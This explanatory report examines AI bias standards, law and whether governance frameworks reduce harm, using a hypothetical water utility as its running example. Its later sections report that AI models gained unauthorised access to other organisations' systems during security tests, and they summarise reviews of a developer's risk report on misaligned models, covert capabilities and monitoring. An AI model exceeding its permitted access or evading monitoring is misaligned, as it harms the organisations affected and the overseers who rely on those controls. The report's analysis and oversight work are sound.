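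The law settles some of these questions, though not always clearly. Schwartz and colleagues explain that US courts generally recognise two forms of illegal bias. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. Living in Southbank is not itself a protected characteristic, but sending crews wherever people complain could have a disparate impact if most of Southbank's residents belonged to an ethnic minority.

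US appeals courts disagree about whether a statistically significant disparity must also be large enough to matter in practice. With a million repair records split evenly between two groups, a gap of 0.3 percentage points would be statistically significant, although no resident would notice it. With only 50 records, even a very harmful gap might not be statistically significant.

Equal results for groups can also hide harm to individuals. Schwartz and colleagues cite disability law, under which an employer may have to change a test so that one person can take it. Similarly, a utility could have the same repair times in both districts and still owe a faster repair to a patient on home dialysis.

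### The bias standards

Two international documents and one European draft deal specifically with bias:

| | ISO/IEC TR 24027 | ISO/IEC TS 12791 | prEN 18283 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2021 | 2024 | Draft, November 2026 |
| Type | Technical report | Technical specification | Draft European standard |
| Main content | Types of bias, and ways to measure and treat it | Techniques for treating unwanted bias | Concepts, measures and requirements |
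| Legal effect | None in itself | None in itself | Presumption of conformity, if the Commission cites it |

ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), uses "bias" more neutrally than most people do. It defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of objects, people or groups, and notes that a model could not classify anything without it. It reserves "unfairness" for results that come from favouritism or unjust discrimination. An engineer who reports that a model "has bias" in this sense may only mean that it distinguishes old pipes from new ones.

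The ISO/IEC report defines 23 types of bias, according to *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023), a set of slides by a delegate to the standards committees. It groups the sources of bias into human thinking, data and engineering decisions. Unlike NIST, ISO/IEC lists societal bias under human thinking. This makes it easier to overlook bias in the utility's replacement budget, which could remain after every prejudiced employee had left. The report also covers demographic parity, equalised odds and two narrower measures that each require only one of the error rates to be equal across groups.

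ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), or TS 12791, is more practical. It follows an AI system from the first idea to its disposal. For the repair model, its controls could work like this:

- **Inception:** identify the people affected, check the sources of data and set acceptance criteria. The utility would include Southbank's residents, record that reports undercount leaks, and decide how large a gap in repairs it will accept.
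- **Design and development:** examine the features, labels and data, and adjust them if necessary. The engineers could weight each Southbank report by 2.5 and each Northside report by 1.25, which turns both totals into 100.
- **Verification:** test the data by themselves, then the running model. A test that used only reported leaks would pass the faulty version, so the utility would need its inspection results here.
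- **Monitoring:** re-evaluate the model in use and watch for outside changes. A new app for reporting leaks might raise the reporting rate in Southbank and make the old weights wrong.

TS 12791 also covers procurement, which is useful because the utility buys its models. But it applies only to classification and regression models, which sort things into categories or predict numbers. The chat assistant does neither, so the utility would need another method for it.

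A definition of representative data can also hide a model's errors in a small district. Under a definition Smith gives, training data are representative if they let a model reach acceptable correctness "for the target population". If the target population is the whole town, the forecasting model's average error of 6% might be acceptable, despite the 12% error in Southbank. The utility should define each district as a separate target population.

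CEN and CENELEC adopted TS 12791 unchanged, but only for provisional use. It is initially valid for three years, and after two years they ask their members whether to make it a full European standard. They approved it in October 2024, so they are due to ask now.

CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18283, a standard on managing bias in AI systems, which the Commission requested to support the AI Act's rules on data. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the committee circulated a working draft in March 2026 and that trade unions proposed more guidance on reducing bias. DIN's German project notice, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), lists a draft edition from November. If the standard moves at the same pace as the one on quality management, the Commission would cite it only weeks before the high-risk rules start to apply.

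The draft covers bias in data and bias from design choices, such as the choice of algorithm. Its scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. This makes the standard easier to apply, because an assessor can compare the model with the written specification. But a utility that never specified equal service could say it had no unwanted bias in Southbank. The final standard should also require organisations to consider bias that the affected people do not want, regardless of the specification.

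In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) doubt that standards bodies can resolve these questions. They argue that a standard may be too vague to help or too rigid for the many different uses of AI, and that the existing ISO/IEC texts avoid the hardest disagreements. They add that experts lack the authority to decide alone, but may never finish if they wait for everyone to agree. The argument is convincing for the choice between measures of fairness. It is weaker for the rest of the work on standards, because experts can agree that a repair model needs testing against inspected leaks without agreeing on what society owes Southbank.

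### The AI Act's rules on data

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Providers must look for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article emphasises systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as the repair model's do.

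The data must also be sufficiently representative and account for where people will use the system. A supplier that trained its pump controller only on data from new suburbs would struggle to show that the data suited Southbank.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A model that schedules routine repairs would probably not count as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, because it does not directly protect the infrastructure. Even if it did, the utility would not have to assess the model's effect on fundamental rights. Much of the unequal service in the examples is therefore outside the Act's main rules on bias, although ordinary laws against discrimination may still apply.

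Testing for bias can require information that organisations are normally not allowed to use. EU data protection law restricts the processing of especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, but nobody can compare a model's results for two ethnic groups without some information about who belongs to each. The original Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They also had to restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete them after correcting the bias and record why they had needed them.

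The July 2026 regulation that postponed the high-risk rules also extended this permission to deployers, and to providers of systems and models that are not high-risk. The Commission had proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary", but the Parliament and the Council insisted on the stricter test.

It makes sense to widen the permission but keep the strict test. The deployer often sees the unequal results first, and many harmful systems are not high-risk. But a list of every customer's ethnic origin would be dangerous if stolen, and the utility doesn't need one to compare repairs in two districts. It can start with addresses and inspected leaks, then compare the districts using published census figures. The larger gap in the rules is that the Act allows organisations to use sensitive data to look for bias in ordinary systems but does not require them to look for it.

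### The dispute in the United States

In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. That month, President Trump also signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The order requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put these principles into contracts.

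The administration has a reasonable case. Its order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, because its developers had put diversity ahead of accuracy. A government is also entitled to decide what it buys. Some ways of pursuing equal outcomes require treating individuals differently because of their group. ISO/IEC gives the example of a hiring system that favours one gender to make up for past underrepresentation, and calls this a "positive effect" of bias. Many Americans would call it discrimination, and in some cases a US court might agree.

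In another order, from December 2025, Trump argued that a state ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. This could happen in the pipe example, where replacing equal numbers of sections in the two districts would leave at least 150 leaking sections in the ground.

Critics respond that the government is imposing its own ideology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in August 2025 that the order on language models would pressure companies to abandon efforts to reduce bias and make their models less accurate. The order begins by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology, which is odd for a rule about neutrality. The repair example supports the critics on accuracy, since correcting for unreported leaks makes the model more accurate as well as fairer.

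The two sides are partly arguing about different cases. Forcing equal results can make a model less accurate if groups really differ, and so can leaving the records uncorrected if only the records differ. An agency cannot tell which case it has without measuring bias, so even a government that rejects equity as a goal has a good reason to keep testing for it.

NIST could follow the White House's instruction and still keep Measure 2.11, under which organisations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. It would have to change Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and a passage that links fairness to equity, but Measure 2.11 doesn't depend on either. How the draft framework that NIST released in December 2026 treats Measure 2.11 matters more to Southbank than how it treats Govern 3. NIST's work on trustworthy AI is also less partisan than the dispute suggests. Schwartz and colleagues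 trace it to a plan that Trump's 2019 order on AI called for.

Other federal changes affect more than wording. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that the administration has withdrawn more than 100 Education Department guidance documents, including one on AI bias. Companies still have duties under statutes and state law. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for compliance staff, advises lenders to keep testing for bias because changes to NIST's framework do not change fair lending laws.

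### Measuring bias in language models

The usual way to test a language model for bias is to give it two requests that differ in only one detail, such as a name. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An et al., 2025) used this method on five models, which scored about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names and qualifications. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

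*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found a larger effect with a more realistic test. When the prompts included details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best 10% of candidates, interview rates favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men by up to 12 percentage points. Telling the models not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests but failed in this one. Altering the models' internal representations of race and gender usually brought the gap below one percentage point.

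The two studies disagree about Black men, probably because they used different models, instructions and CVs. So a result from one test is weak evidence about another employer's system, and it is unsafe to assume which group a model will favour before testing it. Someone who looked only for bias against minorities, or only for "woke" bias, would have misread one of the studies.

Political bias needs a different test. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, which used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might ask for an argument for one party's health policy and then for the other's. Another model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful:

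| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic designed the test and its model did the main grading, so the small differences among the top models mean little. The gap between Llama 4 and the others is harder to dismiss. Developers have replaced most of the models in these three studies, so the methods are now more useful than the scores.

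An organisation can seldom find such effects in its ordinary records. If a utility had 100 job applicants from each of two groups and invited about half to interviews, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points. Even the largest effect in Karvonen and Marks's study could therefore go unnoticed. Paired tests are more sensitive because the two cases in each pair differ in only one detail.

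If the utility started using its chat assistant to rank complaints by urgency, it could test the assistant this way. Engineers could take 1,000 real complaints and submit each one twice, once with a Northside address and once with a Southbank address. If the assistant ranked the Northside version higher in 60 pairs, the Southbank version higher in 20 and both the same in the rest, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The engineers could then remove the address from each complaint before submitting it to the assistant. This test would not reveal the bias in the repair model because unreported leaks leave no complaints to submit.

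## Whether frameworks and certification reduce harm

A paired test could show that the utility's chat assistant ranks Northside's complaints above Southbank's. It is much harder to show that a framework led the utility to run the test, that the utility then fixed the assistant, and that Southbank got faster repairs as a result. People who claim that frameworks work may mean any of four things, each of which needs its own evidence:

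| Claim | Evidence needed | Example at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations adopt a framework | A count of adopters, and of those who could have adopted it | The utility gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| They follow it in practice | Checks by someone who can see internal records and systems | Engineers really do test the forecasts by district |
| Their AI systems improve | Measurements before and after, compared with similar systems elsewhere | The forecast error in Southbank falls from 12% to 6% |
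| Fewer people are harmed | Counts of harm among comparable adopters and non-adopters | Fewer homes lose their water |

If half of all utilities adopted a framework, half of the adopters followed it, and half of those that followed it had a better system as a result, the framework would have helped only one utility in eight. The adoption rate alone would suggest a much larger effect.

### How many organisations use the frameworks?

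There appears to be no reliable count of the organisations using NIST's AI RMF. NIST issues no certificates and lets organisations choose which parts to use, so any survey would group companies that run every test with companies that have only discussed the framework.

ISO/IEC 42001 is still too new for good figures on how many certificates have been issued. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives totals for 16 management standards, including 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 (quality), 676,232 for ISO 14001 (environment) and 542,527 for ISO 45001 (workplace safety), but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. Even the totals for established standards may not be comparable from year to year. The ISO 9001 count was 837,978 a year earlier, and the 76% rise probably reflects a change in who reported rather than real growth.

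Companies announce their own certificates. KPMG (2026) reported in August that its Canadian firm had obtained one, and that the experience would help it advise clients facing the same questions. A consultancy that sells advice on AI governance has an unusually strong reason to get certified, so early adopters like KPMG are a poor guide to what a certificate would do for a small water company. The earliest certificates may also be hard to compare, because ISO published its requirements for certifiers only in July 2025.

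Governments have trouble counting even their own AI systems. New York's state comptroller criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. Agencies may be using more AI, reporting it better, or both.

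### New York City's bias audits

The best evidence on whether organisations follow AI rules comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each race or ethnicity. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool after posting a poor result.

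In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The investigators found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures don't measure compliance, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other criterion, and each employer decides whether its own tool meets that test. The share of covered employers that posted an audit could be anywhere from 5%, if all 391 used a covered tool, to 100%, if only the 18 that posted one did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

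Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. These results are weak evidence that the tools are fair, because an employer with a bad result has good reason not to post it. The fine for posting nothing is at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, continued the search until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. (Local Law 144 does not cover all such software.)

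They also found that missing data could change many of the results. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. It also advances 10 of another 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 40 were women, the tool advanced 55 of 140 women, or 39%, and the ratio falls to 0.79. An auditor who leaves those 40 applicants out can truthfully report 0.90.

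The rules also do not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. A tool could pass the narrower audit even if managers misread its scores and rejected most of the women it recommended.

The state comptroller's office then examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department.

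The sample of 32 companies was also skewed. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the companies came from published research listing those with posted audits. The review therefore could not catch employers that broke the law in the simplest way, by posting nothing.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond responding to complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints. Southbank's utility made the same mistake when it assumed that few reports from a district meant few leaks.

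Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law reduces hiring discrimination, increases it or makes it harder to monitor. Employers would first have to declare which tools they use, including those they consider outside the law.

### Ratings of developers' safety frameworks

Outside assessments of the companies developing the most capable models have mostly rated what the companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% on one it partly addresses, and 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard. Commitments worded as "we may consider" score lower than those worded as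 "we will".

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion:

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
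| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could score three times the median just by adopting commitments that its competitors have already made, so the low median doesn't necessarily mean that the benchmark asks for the impossible. The weakest areas also matter for infrastructure. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk it had not already listed, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

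Small differences between companies' scores are much less informative. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in this rating, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also counted other evidence of safety work. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The scores measure written commitments, and companies do not always keep them. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Companies can also change their commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the May 2025 policy that Stelling and colleagues had rated. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a critic's complaint that the new version abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not show that risk was under control.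 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

The researchers suggest that raising the median framework to the ceiling could make AI substantially safer, but this assumes that better frameworks are associated with lower risk, which nobody appears to have tested.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer with access to a company's internal evidence can learn more about what the company actually does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer did not intend) was low as of July. It supports this conclusion with eight claims, including that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that the company has thought of the important threats.

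Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three members of the evaluation group METR, examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

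When an AI system is judged to be low risk, the reason matters more than the judgment. A utility whose forecasting model can only make recommendations may have no accidents for years, but that doesn't show good risk management if nobody checks the recommendations. Once the utility connects the model to the pumps, its record is very weak evidence of safety. Similarly, a risk that is low because models have limited capabilities stays low only until a much more capable model arrives, and AI capabilities are growing quickly.

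The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight". They saw Anthropic's internal report but no other internal evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a company can more easily accept criticism when it has the power to veto a review, and readers never learn about the reviews that companies block.

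Reviewers have also disagreed with Anthropic about its thresholds. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In November, with much wider access to internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold is too vague to show whether a company kept its promise if the company and an informed reviewer can disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

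Anthropic's report also disclosed that a classifier, an automated filter, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap led Anthropic to revise its past assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. An outsider who read only the framework during those months would have believed that the filter was working.

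### Evidence from older management standards

No study appears to have measured whether an AI framework reduces harm, so the best available evidence comes from older standards. OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001, is the most relevant because it was meant to prevent injuries, which researchers can count.

The difficulty is that safer companies may be more likely to seek certification. Suppose certified factories have 3.8 injuries per 100 workers and similar uncertified ones have 5.7. The certified factories look a third safer. But suppose that before certification they already had only 5.0, against 6.0 elsewhere. Their rate then fell by 24%, while the others' fell by 5% without a certificate:

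0.76 ÷ 0.95 = 0.80

The certificate could then account for a reduction of about 20%, and the rest of the gap was there from the start. This kind of comparison removes differences that stay the same over time, but not changes that happen alongside certification, such as a new director arriving who cares about safety and also wants a certificate.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. It found that workplaces that became certified already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, and that certified workplaces tended to be safer. BSI, which sells certification, reports a sample of roughly 300 certified workplaces and a 20% reduction in injuries and illnesses. It calls this conclusive proof that such a standard brings benefits, which is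 too strong because certification was not assigned at random.

In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) compared the performance of 211 listed US manufacturers after certification with their expected performance. The companies did better than expected on safety, sales growth, productivity and profit. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, so that a fault in one part quickly affects others, which is encouraging for power grids and water networks. But a comparison of six companies in Iran, three of them certified, found that injury rates were no lower in the certified years, though six companies are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

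Research on quality and environmental standards has found broadly similar results. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared nearly 1,000 matched companies in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were more likely to survive and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, examined more than 3,000 US facilities and found that those with ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than others, after accounting for past emissions and the decision to join.

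Altogether, these studies make it plausible that a management standard can modestly reduce the harm it targets. The result carries over to AI only in part:

- A ladder is as dangerous this year as last year, while a supplier may replace an AI model every month.
- An injured worker is inside the company and usually knows about the injury. A resident of Southbank is outside it and may not know that a model set the water pressure.
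- Workplace inspectors have decades of experience of what causes falls and burns. Auditors of AI management systems have had a few years.

The older studies therefore apply best where AI is one part of a physical process that engineers already understand, such as pumping water. They apply much less well to a general-purpose model whose failures nobody has seen yet.

### Do frameworks mainly reward paperwork?

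Critics object that organisations get credit for producing documents, whether or not anyone is safer. Some evidence supports this. New York employers could satisfy the bias audit law with figures that left out applicants of unknown sex, and Gerchick and colleagues mention the danger of "audit washing", in which an audit makes a harmful tool look respectable. Preparing documents also takes time from other work. If the utility's two engineers spend six weeks preparing for an auditor, they can't spend those weeks fitting sensors in Southbank.

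Cotra (2026) takes the objection further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worrying that people want to audit AI developers before there is anything to audit, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. If a company's claim is vague, an auditor's conclusion about it will also be vague.

The counterargument is that documents let people catch mistakes later. State auditors in New York found 17 potential problems only because the companies had posted their audits. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the framework that developer published, which it could not do if the developer had published nothing. Section headings in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* show that Anthropic's report also described a case where unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. Other developers can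 learn from that case without repeating it.

Each side is right about some documents. A record is useful if it contains something that could embarrass its author, such as the 12% error in Southbank, and someone with the power to act reads it. The utility's policy statement that it "takes fairness seriously" meets neither condition.

Liability can discourage companies from keeping honest records, however, as it does for New York employers with poor audit results. Legislators could reduce the incentive to hide such results by penalizing employers more for failing to report than for a poor result, or by giving them limited protection while they fix a problem they have reported. Without such a rule, a company's lawyers may sensibly advise it not to check for problems.

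### What incident databases can show

Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories and voluntary reports, and they are useful for finding out what can go wrong. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible, so an engineer who reads about a frozen sensor in another town can add it to their own utility's list of hazards.

Incident databases are bad at showing how often things go wrong. They seldom record how many systems ran without trouble, so a rise in incidents may only mean that more people use AI. Frameworks also change what people report. Suppose 1,000 certified operators have 40 incidents and report half of them, while 1,000 uncertified operators have 60 and report a fifth. The database would contain 20 incidents from the certified group and 12 from the uncertified group. Certification would seem to increase incidents by two-thirds, although the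 certified operators had a third fewer.

A company can miss incidents when it searches its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It noticed the set only because it was gathering material for an outside evaluator. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

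The number of known incidents rose by a third, although no new incidents had occurred. A regulator who compared Anthropic with a developer that had searched less thoroughly would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which was safer. Databases should therefore record how each case was discovered and how much material the organisation searched.

### A study that could measure an effect on harm

In the most convincing study, a government would offer free support with a framework to a randomly chosen half of a group of small utilities now and to the other half in three years. Researchers would measure the same outcomes in both halves with their own equipment, such as pressure loggers in every district, so that utilities that merely report more problems would not appear to have worse service. They would compare all the utilities offered support now, including any that declined it, with all those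 that had to wait, because the utilities that accept are probably better run.

The main obstacle is that serious failures are rare. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of utility-years needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the yearly rates of failure without and with the framework. If AI interrupts supply at a typical utility once in ten years, and the framework reduces this by 20%, the rates are 0.10 and 0.08, and each group needs about 3,500 utility-years. If only half of the utilities accept the offer, the average reduction falls to 10% and each group needs about 15,000 utility-years, which is not feasible for most countries.

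Researchers could instead count a more common problem that often precedes an interruption, such as the reserve tank falling below its safe level. If this happens twice a year at each utility and the average reduction is again 10%, each group needs about 750 utility-years, or 250 utilities for three years. Each group would need more utility-years if failures came in clusters, for example during heatwaves. Researchers would also have to show separately that preventing low tank levels reduces interruptions.

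No such trial is possible for the developers of the most capable models, because there are only about a dozen such developers, the same laws apply to several of them at once, and the harm that worries people most may happen once or never. Evaluators can still test individual controls. They could plant known violations in a developer's records and count how many its monitoring catches, or switch off a filter under supervision and time how long the staff take to notice.
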